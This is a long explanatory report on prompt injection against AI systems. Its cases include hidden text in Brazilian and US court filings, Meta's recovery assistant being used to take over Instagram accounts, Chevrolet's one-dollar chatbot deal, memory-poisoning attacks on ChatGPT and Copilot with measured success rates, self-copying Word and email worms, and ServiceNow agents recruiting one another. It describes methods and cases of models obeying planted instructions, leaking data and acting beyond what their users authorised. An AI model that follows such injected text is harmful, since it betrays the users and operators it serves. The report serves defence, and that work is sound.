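The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling. Spader still punished the attempt by withdrawing Elliott's permission to file electronically, but he let the lawsuit continue on paper. Elliott had kept hiding text after a warning, including on the morning of the hearing, though the later messages were jokes and a link to a video. White text disappears when a filing is printed. Elliott pointed out to 404 Media that clerks scan paper filings, and that pale grey text might survive printing and scanning. He is probably right, although a person would notice grey text more easily than white.

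Elliott said he had been auditing the court to find out whether software was reading his filings. His instruction was badly suited to that purpose, because a ruling in his favour would have looked the same whether or not the instruction had influenced it.

Three months earlier, on 12 May, a labour court in Parauapebas in northern Brazil had fined two lawyers over white text in a petition. Their client, a farm machine operator, was suing his employer. The text contained an instruction for any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents. The fine was about R$84,250, which was 10% of the value of the claim and half the legal maximum. Sagin quotes the ruling's finding that the offence is complete once the lawyer files the document, whether or not it harms anyone. The hidden text harmed no one in this case because the employer never submitted a defence.

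Accounts differ on who found the text. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* credits Galileu, the AI tool that Brazil's labour courts use, with raising an alert and blocking the suspicious content. So does a statement from the court that built the tool, in the AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026). Sagin writes that the judge noticed something odd about the document. He also warns lawyers not to assume that court systems generally filter out hidden text, because the public documentation mostly describes human review and record-keeping.

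The lawyers denied trying to influence a judge. O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA* reports that they said they had aimed the text at the defence that opposing lawyers would write, and wanted to protect their client from AI. The state bar suspended them for 30 days, and they said they would appeal. According to the translation of the ruling in Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, the court had found that they meant to affect either the opponent's AI or the court's. The text's wording fits the lawyers' account, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job. That hardly excuses them, because a worker's lawyers have no more right to sabotage the employer's defence than the judgment.

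Opposing lawyers may well be the more realistic target. Smith (2026) argues in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* that the solicitor on the other side is the reader most likely to put someone else's document through AI software, to summarise evidence or build a chronology. A client can also give their own lawyer a document containing hidden text, which the lawyer may unknowingly pass on.

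Brazilian judges have since punished more lawyers. *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (PB Agora, 2026) reports that a judge in the state of Paraíba imposed fines of R$32,800 in June, and *Caso inédito* (PB Agora, 2026) reports that an appeal judge refused to suspend them. *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reports that a Supreme Court justice imposed a R$5,000 fine in October. In July, a technical note from Brazil's National Justice Council (CNJ, 2026) described the threat as no longer merely hypothetical. These cases show that people attempt this, but not how often it works. They also include only attempts that somebody noticed, and Smith expects a more competent attacker to leave fewer signs.

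### How to measure the effect on a judgment

When 404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, ChatGPT denied the motion. Asked about prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. The denial shows that the hidden text doesn't always work, but the text may still have influenced the response. 404 Media reports no comparison with a copy that lacked the hidden text, and ChatGPT's description of its own reasoning can't replace that comparison.

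A proper test runs the same model on the same document with and without the hidden text, several times each because answers vary. The researcher can then measure the average change in the score and the share of documents for which the decision changes. Suppose a model reviews scientific papers, a conference accepts those that score at least seven out of ten, and hidden text adds one point to any paper's score. The decision changes only for papers that would otherwise have scored at least six but less than seven. The number of changed decisions depends on how many papers score just below the cutoff as well as on the size of the increase, so a large increase may change few decisions and a small one may change many.

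The same test works for a model that ranks products or grades another model's answers. Jiang and colleagues' shopping experiment was a test of this kind, but their attacker could rewrite the system prompt. A seller who controls only a product page has less control over the model, so the result doesn't show how well hidden text on that page would work.

Even a good test of hidden text misses part of the problem, because an author can also influence a model with visible text, such as an exaggerated claim about the importance of the results. Human reviewers face such claims too, and there is no clear line between persuading a reviewer, whether human or model, and manipulating one.

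### Answers that change for one reader

A planted instruction can include a condition. For example, text in a contract could make an assistant misstate the cancellation fee only when the user works in the finance department, while everyone else gets a correct answer. The model can apply such a condition if its input contains the information needed to check it, and many assistants receive the user's name and organisation along with the question.

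The condition can also be implicit in the task. If the Parauapebas text had worked, it would have weakened a defence drafted from the petition. But someone who asked the same model only for the worker's hiring date would probably have got the right answer, and would have had no reason to suspect the document.

Spot checks are unreliable when a manipulation changes answers only under a certain condition. If the condition is true in a fraction *p* of an application's sessions, the chance that a tester misses it in *n* randomly chosen sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a condition that is true in one session in a thousand, a hundred tests have a 90% chance of missing it. The tester would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and would still have to recognise that the answer was wrong. An attacker who knows who does the testing can choose a condition that is never true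 in the tester's sessions.

Two colleagues might discover the difference by comparing their answers. But models often give different answers to the same question without any attacker, so the colleagues could easily assume this is normal variation.

### Answers that leave something out

A manipulated answer can also mislead by leaving something out, without stating anything false. Adrien Merveille, technical director of the security company Check Point in France, told Clubic about a business that used AI agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. Intruders used a free-text field in a web request to tell the agent to stop logging activity from a particular address for ten minutes. It did, and they later told it to return to normal. Merveille doesn't name the business, so the story is hard to check. An agent that couldn't control the logs and only wrote a daily report on them could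 still leave out those ten minutes.

Smith considers a similar possibility in litigation, where each side must search its own files for relevant documents, often with software. An employee could hide text in an email to make the software skip the message. Smith thinks this risk is easy to exaggerate, because people write most documents before they expect a dispute. The risk is more serious for material they write after a lawsuit becomes likely.

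Omissions are hard to detect because every summary leaves out most of its source. A reader can check each sentence of a contract summary against the contract and find them all true. To discover that the summary should have mentioned the cancellation fee, the reader has to read the contract and decide what matters, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

### What the available checks miss

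Removing hidden text before the model reads the document is a partial remedy. Barracuda recommends this, and Sagin suggests a quick manual version: copying the document into a plain text editor and looking for anything that wasn't visible before. Either method would have caught the hidden text in both court cases. A program can also turn each page into an image and recognise the characters in it, as it would with a scan, so that white text on a white page never reaches the model. But an attacker can write the instruction in plain sight, in a long footer or an appendix that nobody reads. Smith reports that AI providers readily admit that no system can certify a document as free of prompt injection.

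The application can require the model to support each statement with a verbatim quotation, and ordinary code can check that the quoted words appear in the source. The model then can't invent a clause or alter a figure inside a quotation, but it can still leave clauses out. The check also doesn't establish that the source is truthful. If a fraudulent email contains the attacker's account number, the assistant can quote that number exactly. If the program extracted hidden text along with the visible text, the model can quote that too. Each quotation should therefore link to its place on the page, so that the reader can see who wrote it and in what context.

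An independent check has to use something that the attacker didn't write. A second model that reads the same CV also reads the same hidden sentence, so its agreement with the first means little. A clerk who phones the supplier on a number already in the company's records gets much better evidence. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details, but this helps only if the approver looks beyond the assistant's summary. Many judgments, such as whether a paper is important or a candidate is promising, can't be checked against an outside fact.

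People can check such judgments by reading some of the originals. For a shortlist, they need to include rejected applications, because any honest candidates whom an attacker displaced will be among them. Suppose a recruiter interviews ten of 200 applicants and also reads 19 of the 190 rejected CVs, chosen at random. Any particular displaced candidate has a one-in-ten chance of being in that sample. Sampling would probably reveal widespread manipulation but would usually miss a single case.

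The most reliable remedy is to keep the model out of the decision. The recruiter's program could select applicants by fixed rules, such as whether they hold a required licence, and leave a person to read the CVs of those who qualify. Text in a CV cannot change these rules, because they are written in ordinary code. Applicants can still lie about the licence, and the rules may reject a good candidate with an unusual background. Reading every qualifying CV also takes time, which the employer wanted the model to save.

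Many institutions compromise by letting the model draft and having a person decide. Sagin cites a 2025 resolution by the National Justice Council that forbids Brazilian judges from letting AI decide cases without their critical review. CIJMG (2026), a technical note for the courts of Minas Gerais, calls the judge's own caution and constant human control the most effective barrier. Human review works best when the judge reads the filings as well as the draft, because a judge who starts from the draft may not notice what is missing from it.

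Even a careful judge can review only what reaches the court. If the Parauapebas text had worked on the employer's lawyers, the judge would have received a weak defence that looked like a weak lawyer's work. In recruiting, the person who makes the final decision chooses only among the candidates who passed the model's screening, and so never considers Ben.

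## When the user of a public assistant is the attacker

A company's public support assistant is much easier to attack than software that processes CVs or court filings, because anyone can open a chat, read the replies and reword a request that fails. Someone who hides text in a document has to guess what software will process it, and usually never sees the output. An attacker in a chat can also claim to be a customer, and the model can't verify this from the text alone.

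Being the user also makes it easier to steal private data. A hostile user can read the data in the application's answers, whereas the author of a planted email needs a way to send it out, such as an image that loads from their server. The operator can therefore block every link and image and still lose whatever the model can read during the conversation. The victims are the operator and its other customers, including people who have never used the assistant.

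### The Meta support assistant

In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant for people locked out of Facebook or Instagram. Meta promised it would make recovering an account "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta rolled out the assistant in March 2026.

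Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions for using Meta's AI assistant to take over other people's accounts began to spread on Telegram on 31 May. That weekend, intruders defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian messages. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also lists the cosmetics chain Sephora's account among those taken over.

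The attacker posed as the account's owner. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, includes screenshots of a prompt about having been hacked, followed by a request to send a verification code to an address not registered with the account. The assistant sent the code there. After the attacker pasted it into the chat, a button for resetting the password appeared. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* cites TechCrunch for this last step. TechCrunch checked that the code arrived in the attacker's mailbox.

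The attacker also had to appear to be near the owner's usual location. A VPN, which makes a connection seem to come from somewhere else, was enough. Meta had said in December that its systems were better than ever at recognising familiar locations, but location is weak evidence of identity because anyone with a VPN can choose where they appear to be.

Meta blamed a bug outside the model. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system should have compared the email address a person supplied with the one on the account and rejected the request if they didn't match. Because of the bug, it didn't do this properly and sent password reset links to addresses that weren't on the account. The attacker could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a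 code from the owner's phone.

The New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) gives figures from Meta's internal documents. The attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts. Intruders got into 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Two-factor authentication probably kept intruders out of some of the other accounts, since a new password alone wouldn't open a protected account.

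The official filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. Meta counted accounts that lacked two-factor authentication, had a password reset through the tool, and had probably been accessed by an intruder. The count may be too high because, as SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* notes, the rightful owners may have made some of those resets.

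The victims' accounts lost both integrity and confidentiality. Intruders changed passwords and usernames and published posts in the victims' names. They could also read direct messages, dates of birth and contact details, and reach linked services, though Meta says it doesn't know what they looked at.

The Maine filing dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March, while Isaac and Tan write that hackers discovered it in May. In Meta's records, each takeover probably looked like a customer recovering an account, which may be why the breach wasn't discovered sooner.

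Some users dispute that two-factor authentication protected them and that Meta fixed the flaw promptly. In Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, Jane Manchun Wong, known for examining the code of popular apps, says that after Meta had declared the issue resolved, she lost a secondary account that had two-factor authentication. Members of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat, and that scripts could still reach the assistant directly.

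Nobody has confirmed these claims, and the later victims may have lost their accounts in some other way. Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attack. If the claim about the button were true, though, the fix would have stopped only people who used the ordinary page, because hiding a function from a web page doesn't remove it from the server.

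### Why so little manipulation was needed

To return an account safely, the program must verify that the person asking for it is the owner. A code sent to the registered email address is decent evidence, because only the owner should be able to read it. If the program instead sends the code to an address the person has just typed in, a correct code shows only that they have access to that address.

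The model made little difference to this. If Meta had put the same recovery function behind an ordinary web form with fields for a username and an email address, attackers could have taken over accounts just as easily. A working address check would have protected the accounts even if the attacker had complete control of the model, because the program would have rejected every request to send a reset link to a stranger's address.

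Willison therefore thinks the case "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection. The attackers asked for something the assistant was built to do, so they didn't have to disguise an instruction or get the model to ignore a rule. The program failed to check whether they were entitled to it, which was chiefly a failure of authorisation, the part of a system that decides what each person may do.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent wasn't to blame. He is right about where the bug was, but Meta had also decided to let an assistant take a stranger through the whole recovery process in one conversation, which is what Willison objects to. A human support worker might have hesitated before attaching a new address to the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. But con artists fool support workers too, so a person's suspicion shouldn't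 be the only safeguard either.

Isaac and Tan report that one Meta employee wrote to colleagues that "adversarial attack vectors are always adapting". These attackers adapted to the location check by using a VPN, but they didn't have to find a way around the email check because it wasn't working properly.

The assistant was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It had permission to start a recovery for any account, and it used that permission on behalf of people who had none. David C doubts that anyone can fully fix this confusion in a language model, but ordinary code can fix this case. The program has access to the registered address, and nothing a user types into the chat can make a different address match it.

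Some account owners have lost access to their registered mailbox as well as their password, and a strict comparison locks them out for good. A company can accept other evidence from them, such as an identity document, or impose a waiting period during which it sends a warning to the old address, so that the real owner can object if someone else made the request. It can't safely let the model make exceptions for convincing stories, because a stranger could tell the same ones.

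Meta credits its automated support agents with a 30% rise last year in the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. According to the internal documents, it paused one experiment with a password chat and left its other products running. Dagens PS has since reported that Meta plans to offer the same function in more countries.

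### Records the model can read and the user can't

The recovery tool let strangers change accounts. A model with broad access to a company's records can also let customers read each other's data, even if the website is secure. nccdavid described this weakness in 2024, using a simplified application in which one server holds protected records and other programs request them through an internal interface. The website uses that interface but lets each customer see only their own records. The model uses it without that limit because it has to compare the financial records of several customers. A customer who can't open someone else's record on the website can try asking the model for it.

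Developers can overlook this because an internal interface that customers never see seems private. nccdavid advises treating any internal function that a model can call as if it were public. Each function then needs to check who is making the request and what they are allowed to access.

Where that check takes place matters a great deal. Suppose an online shop's assistant answers questions about orders by calling a function that accepts a customer number and returns that customer's orders. The function's database login can read every order in the shop, and the developer uses the system prompt to instruct the model to look up only the signed-in customer.

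When Maya signs in and asks about her parcel, the model supplies her number and gets her orders. If she asks for Omar's orders, the model should refuse. But it bases that decision on text, some of which Maya writes, so she can claim to be Omar's wife or the shop's manager.

Maya may also be able to forge the customer details that the model reads. nccdavid describes applications that join a customer's username, balance, account description and question into one block of text, each on its own line, before passing it to the model. Customers write their own descriptions, so if the program doesn't remove line breaks, a customer can add a line that looks like a genuine field, such as a higher balance. In the shop, Maya could use the delivery note on her account to give herself a second customer number.

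A better design doesn't let the model choose the customer. The program takes Maya's number from her login session and puts it into the database query itself:

`select * from orders where customer_id = ?`

The developer can also have the database apply this condition to every query made under Maya's identity, so that a programmer who forgets it in one function doesn't expose everyone's orders.

| Request, with Maya signed in | The model decides | The database decides |
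|---|---|---|
| Maya's orders | Returns them | Returns them |
| Omar's orders | Probably refuses | Returns nothing |
| Omar's orders, with a story that Maya is the manager | May return them | Returns nothing |

The database gives the same answer however cleverly Maya writes, so the shop has a guarantee about its orders table. It holds only if the session is really Maya's, and it covers only data that the database protects this way. If the assistant can also search old support chats through a login that reads all of them, it may find Omar's address there.

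This check also doesn't establish whether Maya is owed a refund. She is entitled to see her own order and perhaps to cancel it, but a manipulated model might refund it after she has received the goods. The program needs separate rules for refunds, such as a time limit and a maximum amount.

Some useful questions become harder to answer. If Maya asks how her spending compares with other customers', the model can no longer read their records. The developer can instead have ordinary code calculate an average and give the model only the result. The average must cover enough people, because if it covered only Maya and Omar, she could work out his spending from the average and her own spending.

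Account recovery can't use this design unchanged, because a locked-out user has no session to supply the customer number. That is why the comparison with the registered address mattered so much in Meta's case.

### Why a system prompt can't keep a secret

The system prompt is part of the model's input in every conversation, so users can often extract it, as Rehberger points out. nccdavid gives the example of a prompt that contains an access key and an instruction never to reveal it. A filter that blocks replies containing the key would miss it if the model gave it one letter at a time or in a standard encoding. Altered web addresses pose the same difficulty, but an attacker using a public assistant can read the result directly in the chat.

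Extracting system prompts has become a hobby. Willison quotes Richard Weiss, who extracted Claude Opus 4.5's system message on the model's release day. Weiss had often seen Claude models invent sections at the start of such messages, so an extracted prompt can be partly fictional. Repeating the request in different words gives better evidence, because an invented passage is less likely than a real one to reappear unchanged.

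The damage from extracting a prompt depends on what the operator put in it. An access key is the worst case, because an attacker may be able to use it outside the application, where the application's restrictions don't apply. A prompt might also contain the largest discount a sales assistant may offer, or plans for an unannounced product. If the application inserts details about individual customers into the prompt, extracting it may reveal those too.

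Most other prompts can leak without much harm. If the shop's prompt contains its opening hours, a preferred tone and a list of topics to avoid, a competitor may copy the wording or a journalist may make fun of it. Learning which functions the model can call and which rules it is supposed to follow does help an attacker plan an attack, but it doesn't give anyone permission to read a record. Even if Maya had the whole prompt, the database would return nothing when she asked for Omar's orders.

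An operator can test a prompt by imagining it printed on the company's home page. If that would let a visitor do something they couldn't do before, the prompt contains a secret or a rule that belongs elsewhere. The surrounding program can hold an access key and attach it to requests, so the model never receives it. The program can also reject discounts above a set limit. A customer who learns the limit may still bargain harder, so a limit that must stay secret shouldn't be in the prompt.

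### Promises made in the operator's name

A hostile user can also make an assistant say things that its operator never would. In December 2023, Chris Bakke told a ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with whatever the customer said and to describe its replies as legally binding offers. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe SUV for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. He posted the conversation online but didn't get the car.

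This was direct prompt injection, and it compromised the integrity of the chatbot's answers. The harm to the dealership was mostly embarrassment, because the chatbot could only write text. Bakke would probably have had a weak claim to the car. Under contract law, an offer generally means what a reasonable person would understand it to mean, and Bakke could hardly have believed that the dealership meant words he had just dictated to its chatbot.

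The dealership would have been worse off if the chatbot could have completed a sale. Isaac and Tan report that in June 2026 Meta introduced a "business agent" that lets companies automate bookings and transactions on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. If a company let such an agent set the price, a one-dollar sale could go through before anyone there read the conversation. The program should take the price from the catalogue and let the model describe the product.

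An operator can also be liable for what its chatbot says even when nobody has attacked it. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. The airline refused to pay.

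Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

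Nobody manipulated Air Canada's chatbot, and the tribunal's decision doesn't establish that it used a language model. The case is therefore evidence about who pays for a wrong answer, not about how easily an attacker can cause one. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

The tribunal's reasoning helps separate honest customers from attackers. Moffatt believed what the chatbot told him and spent money because of it. Bakke wrote the terms himself, so they couldn't have misled him. If a third person plants a false refund policy in a product review and the shop's assistant repeats it to an honest customer, that customer has relied on the shop's own website, just as Moffatt did. Under the tribunal's reasoning, the shop would probably have to pay.

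A dishonest customer could also pretend to be in Moffatt's position by manipulating the assistant early in a conversation and saving only its final reply. An operator that keeps the whole conversation can show where the promise came from. It would also need to keep the text the assistant retrieved to recognise the planted review.

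## How a manipulation persists and spreads

A false refund policy planted in a review misleads customers only until the shop deletes the review. But some manipulations outlast the text that caused them, because the application copies that text, or a conclusion based on it, somewhere it will be read again. The copy may be in the assistant's memory, a document it writes, a message to another agent or its summary of a long session. The next reader usually has no record of who wrote the original.

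Saved notes can defeat a precaution that works within a single session. Suppose the mail assistant's program stops it from sending email for the rest of a session once it opens a stranger's email. That email can still make the assistant save a note listing the stranger's address as the new address of the owner's partner. The next morning, the program starts a new session with every permission restored and loads the note. When the owner asks the assistant to forward a flight number to the partner, the assistant sends it to the stranger, even though it hasn't opened a stranger's email in that session. Under the worst-case assumption, the attacker controls the new session as soon as the program loads the note, before the owner types anything.

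### Memory

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so the surrounding program stores notes for it in a file or database. The model writes a note by making a tool call. In later sessions, the program either adds the notes to the input automatically or lets the model search them.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent can end up writing a note. Text in its input may tell it to remember something. Its system prompt may tell it to save anything useful. The program may have it summarize a session that ends or grows too long. Some agents also save a finished task as a procedure for similar tasks. Only the first way requires the attacker's text to include an explicit order to remember something. For the others, the text just has to seem worth keeping. One of the paper's examples is a network guide that tells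 staff to re-enter their wifi passwords on a particular website. An agent that saves this as company policy may later send an employee there.

In September 2024, Rehberger showed that an attacker could use ChatGPT's memory to keep stealing a user's data. A web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory. From then on, the Mac app sent the attacker whatever the user typed and whatever ChatGPT replied, even in new conversations, by putting the text in image addresses. OpenAI blocked this method in the app, but a web page could still make ChatGPT save a memory.

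Radware's ZombieAgent used memory more flexibly. A shared file made ChatGPT save a rule that, whenever the user sent a message, it should look for a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it. The attacker could then change the instructions by sending a new email, without altering the memory again.

Rehberger later found a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. The user uploads a biography of Albert Einstein with instructions buried in the middle and asks for a summary. Copilot gives a normal summary, asks whether it was helpful, and saves a memory whether the user answers yes or no. In later conversations, whenever the user mentions a password or code, Copilot creates a small web page that loads a font from the attacker's server, with the secret in the font's address. Microsoft reported fixing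 the memory flaw in December 2025 and the font leak in March 2026.

Copilot's memory was on by default, and the only sign of the change was a small "Memory updated" line in the chat. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to memory were not recorded in the audit log, so a company investigating a leak might be unable to tell when the false memory appeared. Rehberger suggests that an assistant save a memory automatically only if the user's original message clearly called for it, and otherwise propose the memory and wait for approval.

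### How often poisoned memories work

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In each of 3,240 test cases, they placed the attacker's text in material for an ordinary task, such as a file or an email. After the task, they checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction. They then opened a new session and asked a related question to see whether the agent followed the instruction. They used another model to judge both steps and checked a sample of its judgments by hand.

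Their second rate covers only cases in which the agent had saved the instruction. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that influenced a later session:

| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | Acted on, if saved | Both | Hermes: saved | Acted on, if saved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Order that waits for the user to agree | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
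| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| False step in a saved procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average of the column | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

The attacks were about eight times as effective on Hermes as on OpenClaw, although both agents used the same model. Hermes saves notes more freely, and its program puts them in the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its notes only when the model decides to search them. A developer can therefore reduce the risk considerably without changing the model, by limiting what the agent saves and when it loads its notes, but the agent will remember fewer useful things.

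These rates might not carry over to other models. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers also supplied the attacker's text, labelled as untrusted, alongside the user's question instead of having the agent fetch it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 long tasks that each covered several sessions. All five were vulnerable, but the effects again varied widely.

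Prompt-injection detectors provide limited protection. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs of manipulation, such as an order to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining it on memory attacks didn't improve its results. *MemPoison* (2026) similarly reports that defences applied when an agent writes to memory are much weaker against attacks that go beyond direct corruption.

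### Companies that plant preferences

The memory attacks described so far were demonstrations or tests, but companies have also tried to plant memories in the assistants of ordinary users. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts for doing this in links that appeared in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, including one that sold security products. The companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for making these buttons is marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

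Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many assistants saved a preference or whether any user bought something because of one. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier is hypothetical. But the method is hard to filter by source, because the company's text arrives as the user's own message, and even a program that distrusts text from web pages would treat it as the user's request.

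A planted preference can also help people other than the company that planted it. If an assistant learns to trust a website, it may also trust comments that strangers post there.

Users have to find an unwanted memory before they can delete it. In June 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed that a web page could make Copilot save such a memory when a user asked it to summarize the page. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the memory persisted across the victim's web and work sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft has since fixed this for all its customers.

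### Documents and emails that carry the instructions onward

Another of Måløy's findings, published on 28 July, didn't depend on memory. Copilot for Word can draft and edit documents using other files as sources. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Måløy hid instructions in one such file using white, eight-point text. The software removes colour and font size before it passes the text to the model, so the model received the hidden instructions with the rest of the text. Copilot halved the financial figures in the report it was working on and copied the instructions into that report. The report could then infect other documents, even if someone had deleted the original file. Willison (2026) had seen plenty of hidden white text, but none designed to copy itself.

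An infected document spreads its instructions only if someone uses it as a source for Copilot or Copilot finds it while searching the user's OneDrive for relevant files (CyberInsider, 2026); opening it isn't enough. Copilot then has to follow the instructions and copy them into a new document accurately enough for them to work again, and someone has to use that document as a source in turn.

How widely the worm spreads depends on how people reuse their documents. If an infected document is reused in *k* new ones on average, and Copilot copies the instructions into each with probability *p*, it produces an average of *kp* new carriers. The worm tends to grow if *kp* is greater than one and otherwise dies out. An infected template used for 50 reports would infect five of them on average even if Copilot copied the instructions only one time in ten. Måløy's demonstration doesn't establish the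 value of *k* or *p* in a real company.

Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft on 6 March. In early April, Microsoft released a new editing feature that blocked his original wording, but a reworded version still worked. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, and iTnews reports that Måløy had bypassed its protections by the next day. CyberInsider notes that Microsoft's measures did block his original attacks. He published the method 144 days after his first report but withheld the exact wording.

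Måløy argues that a model has to read untrusted text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has already influenced the model. This is a good argument against asking the model to protect itself. Ordinary code could stop this version of the worm by deleting hidden text before the model reads it, but that wouldn't stop a version with visible instructions. For now, Måløy advises users to check source documents and review whatever Copilot has edited. The reviewer needs to compare the figures with an original from outside the infected chain, because a halved number can look plausible.

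In 2024, researchers demonstrated a similar worm for email, which they called Morris II after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. The abstract of their paper, *ComPromptMized*, reproduced in Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, describes "adversarial self-replicating prompts", meaning text that makes a model repeat that text in its output. They tested the worm on email assistants that retrieved earlier messages when drafting replies. A reply could therefore contain the attacker's text, which the recipient's assistant would store and later include in its own replies. The researchers used the worm to send spam and steal personal data.

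The email worm can spread much faster than the Word worm if the assistants reply automatically, because nobody has to choose a source document or send a file. Requiring a person to approve each reply would slow the email worm only if that person noticed the extra text. Both worms are demonstrations, and none of these accounts reports an infection outside the researchers' tests.

### Agents that recruit other agents

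A manipulated agent can also pass its instructions to another agent with more authority. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets, and its AI agents can find one another and share work. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni described a test in which someone with few permissions put instructions in a ticket. An employee with greater access later asked an agent to process the ticket. That agent had a harmless job and lacked the tools to carry out the instructions, so it passed them to another agent that could read and change records.

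The second agent ran with the permissions of the employee who started the task, so the ticket's author could use it to copy confidential records or give themselves a more powerful role. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on.

ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed, and clarified its documentation. This is true in that no access check failed. By default, the agents belonged to the same team and could discover one another, and the employee was entitled to change the records. But no access check failed in Hardy's case either, because the compiler had permission to overwrite the billing file. As with Cline's helper, reviewing only the ticket-reading agent would have missed the danger.

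AppOmni recommended that a person supervise powerful agents and that companies put agents with different duties in separate teams. Separate teams offer the stronger protection because an agent can't recruit the record-keeping agent without being able to contact it, whatever the ticket contains. AppOmni's attack was a test, with no known victim.

Messages between agents can also hide who wrote the original instruction. When Anthropic's Claude Code delegates part of a task to a helper agent, the main agent writes the helper's instructions, and the program delivers them as a message from the user. If text from a hostile web page has influenced those instructions, the helper still receives them with a user's full authority.

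### Summaries that lose track of who wrote what

An agent's own summaries cause the same problem within a single session. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches the limit, the program has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Before compaction, role tags at least record which text came from the user and which from a web page, but the summary mixes the two into a single text.

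*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the program inserted the summary as a message from the user. The code of eight other agent programs does the same.

An attacker whose text gets into the user's request can gain permissions as well as influence over the model. Some defences use the request to decide what an agent may do. Progent, for example, has a model read the request and write a list of permitted tool calls, which ordinary code then enforces. This design is strong as long as the request contains only the user's words, because the attacker's text then never reaches the model that writes the list.

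Fei and colleagues describe a banking agent whose user asks how much they spent in March. One of the transactions contains an order to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering a question about spending doesn't require one. When the session grows too long and is summarized, the summary records the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and writes a new list of permitted actions that allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

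They tested whether the summary's position was responsible. The attacker's account appeared in the new list in 16 of 30 banking tests when the summary was in the user's position, and in none of 28 when the same summaries were labelled as tool results. The relabelled summaries still contained the account number, so changing the label was enough to keep it out of the list.

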